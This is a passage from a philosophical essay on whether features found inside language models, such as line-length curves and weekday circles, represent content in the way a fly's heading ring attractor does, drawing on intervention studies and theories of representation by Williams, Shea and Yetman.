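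Researchers have only partly tested the features themselves. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count along its curve, the change lasted long enough to affect the output. But they made it at three neighbouring layers and two tokens, so it is unclear how long a single change would last. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved vectors off the weekday curve at layer 28, the outputs became unnatural, so the last few layers didn't return the vectors to the curve. An experiment that displaced one feature at an early layer, both along its curve and away from it, would give better evidence of something like a ring attractor if only the displacement along the curve persisted.

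### Carrying a state from token to token

A ring attractor updates its heading by adding each turn to the last estimate. A language model can track the number of characters in a line without adding to its last total, by recounting from the line break at every token. If the tokens after a line break have 4, 5 and 3 characters, both methods give totals of 4, 9 and 12. But if someone changes the second total from 9 to 14, adding the next length gives 17, while recounting still gives 12.

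The fly's ring uses the first method, so an error stays until a landmark corrects it. The counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly use the second, because each token's count comes from attention to the line break and to recent tokens. Heads in the second layer also use the first layer's estimates, so a disturbance at one token could still spread to later ones.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that seems to settle and stay stable. They gave Llama 3.2 a thousand random numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700. The model's vectors lay on a curve that followed the mean of the numbers it had seen. After the switch, the mean of its predictions soon reached 700, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The researchers describe the two positions where the vectors settled as attractors. But the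 model was still receiving numbers, so each position had a steady input to maintain it, just as the light sensors on the swivel chair do while the lamp is on.

The text a model has already written can also keep it on the same course. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports attempts to correct false answers by changing the activity at one layer while the model was writing. The change corrected 29.2 per cent of answers when made near the start, and 12.5 per cent when made two steps later. Sustaining it for four steps raised the rate to 33.3 per cent. The paper attributes this pattern to the difficulty of escaping an attractor. A simpler explanation is that the wrong words were already in the text, where later tokens could attend to them. That could keep the model on a wrong answer without any attractor in its internal activity.

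### A compass needle and a calendar

A bump's position corresponds to the animal's heading at one moment. The weekday circle is an arrangement that researchers find by comparing a model's activity across many prompts. In "Two days from Monday is", the point for Monday marks the day the text mentions and doesn't imply that today is Monday. The circle could be wrong if it put Tuesday after Wednesday, but that would be a lasting error about how the days are related. A state that tracked the current day through a story, advancing whenever a new day began, would be more like the bump.

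In one respect, the vectors for the days of the week make a better structure than the ring does. Facchin objected that a ring's bumps can't be parts of one object because they never exist at the same time. When a prompt mentions all seven days, their vectors exist together at different tokens, and later attention heads can compare them.

The content of points between the days is less clear. A head can point in any direction, but there are only seven weekdays, and the curve that Wurgaft and colleagues drew between them was partly their own choice. The words "very early" and "very late" do move a day's point towards its neighbours, so some positions in between have a use. Character counts are also whole numbers, but they lie close together on their curve. When Gurnee and colleagues decoded the count after the second layer, they were typically off by about five characters. On Heemskerk's view,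 which limits content to what later processing can distinguish, a point on this curve might mean "about 42 characters" if later layers can't distinguish counts more precisely than that.

The mapping from states to contents is also more stable in a language model than in a fly. A fly's offset can change within minutes, and it differs between flies in the same scene. Two models trained from different random starting points might also place Monday in different directions, but a trained model's connections normally stay the same while it is in use. If an experimenter moves a point from Monday's place to Thursday's, the model has had no chance to learn a new meaning for that place. A fly's offset could change after an experimenter displaces its bump, which could make it hard to tell an error from a change of meaning.

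Context can still rearrange a model's vectors. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which prompting a model with a random walk on a lattice shaped the vectors of the words in the walk.

### Words or the things they name

A model trained only on text never experiences the things the text describes, such as a Monday. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether such a model could still represent things outside text. The strongest doubt comes from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). An octopus taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and then takes the place of one of them. It might send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal with the fruit.

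Structural correspondence seems to offer a way round this, because it doesn't require contact. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activity for colour words with the colours themselves, and found that the similarities among the first partly matched those among the second. Williams warns that such a match may be a by-product. If the model's states match the way people use the words, and people's use of the words matches the colours, then the states match the colours too:

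V(v_i, v_j) ↔ W(w_i, w_j) ↔ H(h_i, h_j)

V is a relation between internal states, W is a relation between words as people use them, and H is a relation between the things the words name. If V matches W and W matches H, then V also matches H, even if the model succeeds only because V matches W.

The month circle could be a by-product of this kind. Karkada and colleagues model the probability of word i at time of year t as

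P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where t_i is the word's own season and g is largest when the word is in season. Averaged over the year, how often two words occur together then depends only on the interval between their seasons, which is what produces a circle. But t could be the real season, when people ski, or the season that a passage is about, which is a property of the text. The equation is the same for both.

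Williams divides Shea's requirement that the system exploit a correspondence into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the relation between the internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside the head, but they fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector, and that adding the same vector to its activity for "China" gave "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and Williams acknowledges that the claim that the model compares one pair of vectors with another is partly speculation.

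A correspondence is success-relevant if the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the neural distances, the asteroids wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

The content therefore depends on the task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now an error if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is still right if the task is to predict the next word people are likely to write.

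To identify the task, Williams looks at what stabilised the model's behaviour. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts its connections according to how well it predicted the actual next token. The algorithm does this whether the text is true or false, so the task is to produce probable text. In feedback training, people compare answers by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and a second network learns their preferences and supplies a reward. An answer's truth can then be part of why the model tends to give it, so Williams argues that such a model can have the task of giving true answers.

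A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków would also reward "Warsaw", so one might say that feedback training selects for what raters believe. Williams could answer that raters' beliefs are mostly true, and that occasional mistakes don't change the task. A frog's tongue is for catching flies even though it sometimes catches something else. This answer is weaker for questions on which most raters are wrong.

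Even when a model's task is settled, the task doesn't determine which correspondence the model exploits. A pre-trained model might work out a country's true capital as a step towards predicting the probable next word, then give a different answer when the text imitates someone who is bad at geography. A model trained with feedback might still rely on word associations that usually give the true answer.

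Williams proposes testing this where facts and word statistics differ. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney". Experimenters would adjust the model's activity to fit the real capitals, then the word statistics, more closely, and see which change improved performance more. Better performance means more probable words for a pre-trained model and more true answers for a model trained with feedback.

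Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' activity for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But they didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics. They also scored pre-trained models on whether their answers were true, which is the wrong measure by Williams's standard.

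Experimenters could run a similar test on the days of the week. If people mention Monday and Friday together more often than their positions in the week would predict, experimenters could move the seven points towards even spacing or towards the spacing that word statistics predict, and compare the effects on different tasks.

### What interventions leave open

One could object that this test is unnecessary, because experimenters have already changed the weekday circle and seen the answers change. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In practice, researchers use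 interventions to find out whether a system can exploit the information.

Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success because the same map can lead to success or failure. Someone who confuses north and south when reading a map of Toronto will reliably get lost, but still has a map.

By these conditions, the positions on the weekday circle very probably represent something. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and the interventions don't settle this. If we replace Monday's point with Thursday's, the model should complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday", whether the point stands for the day, the word "Thursday", or the number that the model uses for Thursday in its sum. Yetman's third condition doesn't decide between these possibilities either, because we can describe the answer as behaviour related to days or to words.

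An exception to the usual order of days could distinguish content about days from content about words. When Samoa moved across the date line in 2011, it went straight from Thursday 29 December to Saturday 31 December. Suppose another island did the same and no training text mentioned it. "Friday" would still be the likely word after "the day after Thursday was", but it would be false of that week on the island. Whether a model that predicted "Friday" had made a mistake would again depend on its task.

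Interventions are more informative in the fly because their effects in the world can be judged by the fly's own goal. When researchers displaced the bump, the fly left the course it had been keeping, and so failed at that goal. Displacing a language model's representation of a weekday makes it produce a different word, and researchers can't tell whether that is a failure without knowing whether the model's task was to produce a likely word or a true one.

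### Is the line-length curve the closest parallel?

The line-length curve largely avoids this dispute because it tracks a property of the text itself. The dispute arose over Warsaw and Kraków because a sentence can be likely but false. In a document with lines of up to 50 characters, however, the likely place for a break depends on how many characters the line really has. Pre-training therefore selects for an accurate count, and feedback training isn't needed to explain why accuracy matters.

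Textual content isn't trivial here. The document is outside the model, as the room is outside the fly, and the model has to compute the count and can get it wrong.

Williams's worry about by-products applies on a smaller scale, since the number of characters usually rises with the number of tokens. But the counting heads adjust the token count for longer or shorter tokens, so the curve follows characters better than a plain token count would. Characters also determine where the line has to end. With a limit of 50 characters, ten tokens fit if they have 4 characters each but not if they have 6. Characters are therefore the better candidate for the content.

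The curve resembles the heading ring in that it tracks a current quantity, a count that changes with each token, and later layers use it to decide whether the next word fits. A line break also sets the starting point of the count, as a landmark sets the ring's offset. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that respond near the end of a line to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

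When the model starts its count from the string "@@", its state may be wrong, or its frame of reference may have moved. Such a count might be correct in a record of code changes. In the "aluminum" example, however, the limit still applied to the whole line, and the model failed to predict the line break. This supports calling the count an error, and the researchers suggest that the model may be applying a habit learned from code to ordinary prose.

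The main difference is in the dynamics. The model can count again at each token because the earlier text is still available, whereas a fly in the dark has to keep track of its heading without visual evidence. Someone who thinks that a representation must be able to guide behaviour in the absence of its target could therefore deny that the curve is a representation. Shea's theory doesn't require a self-sustaining state, and there is a good case that the curve has content on that theory, because its match with the count explains successful predictions. Because the curve has two ends, it is also more like the network that stores eye position, whose stable states form a line, than like a ring.

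Of the features described here, the line-length curve is most like the heading ring in what it does, though it works differently. It is a poor guide to whether language models represent the world beyond text. If every character is 2.5 millimetres wide, a line of 42 characters is 105 millimetres long, so the curve also corresponds to a distance on paper. But "aluminum" would have to go on the next line at any type size, so the distance doesn't help explain where the model breaks the line.
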